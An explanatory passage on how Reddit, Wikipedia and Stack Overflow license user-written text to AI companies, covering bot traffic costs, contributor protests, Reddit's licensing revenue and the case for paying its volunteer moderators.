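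Supporters of licensing argue that the fees pay for upkeep, which bots can make more expensive. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that bots caused at least 65% of its most expensive traffic. Licensing also gives a platform a reason to keep AI text out. Jen Wong, Reddit's chief operating officer, told AdExchanger in *Reddit is training the robots* that "we need and want humans on Reddit", because their experiences make its posts valuable.

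Critics reply that contributors wrote for everybody, and that a licence benefits only the few companies that can afford one. Universities, small developers and open datasets lose the text. Contributors may also resent the sale. When Stack Overflow announced its own deal with OpenAI in May 2024, some users deleted or defaced their best answers in protest. The company restored the answers and suspended accounts.

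A site can charge AI companies without closing itself off. The Wikimedia Foundation sells them fast, well-organised feeds of Wikipedia, and its customers include Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Anyone can still copy the articles for free, so the companies are paying for convenience. This suits Wikipedia, whose licence lets anyone reuse its text. Reddit could not charge nearly as much if every crawler could take the same posts for free, so its income from AI companies depends on keeping out crawlers that don't pay. Most of Reddit is still free to read, but it is no longer a commons for people who build models.

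Reddit's moderators get almost none of the money it earns from licensing data. In 2025 the company earned about $140 million, roughly 6% of its revenue, from a category that consists mostly of data licences. When it went public in 2024, it let moderators and active users buy shares at the initial offering price. But it pays moderators no wage, and its rules forbid them to take payment from outsiders for their moderation decisions.

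Paying Reddit's moderators would cost little compared with its licence income. Hanlin Li and colleagues (2022) used activity logs to estimate that the moderators worked at least 466 hours a day in 2020, worth $3.4 million a year at $20 an hour, or about 2.4% of the 2025 licence income. The logs don't include discussions among moderators, and the estimate predates ChatGPT, but even ten times as much work would cost about a quarter of that income. But platforms have a legal reason to be wary. In 1999, volunteers who had moderated AOL's chat rooms and message boards in return for free or cheaper accounts sued for back wages, and AOL eventually settled for $15 million.
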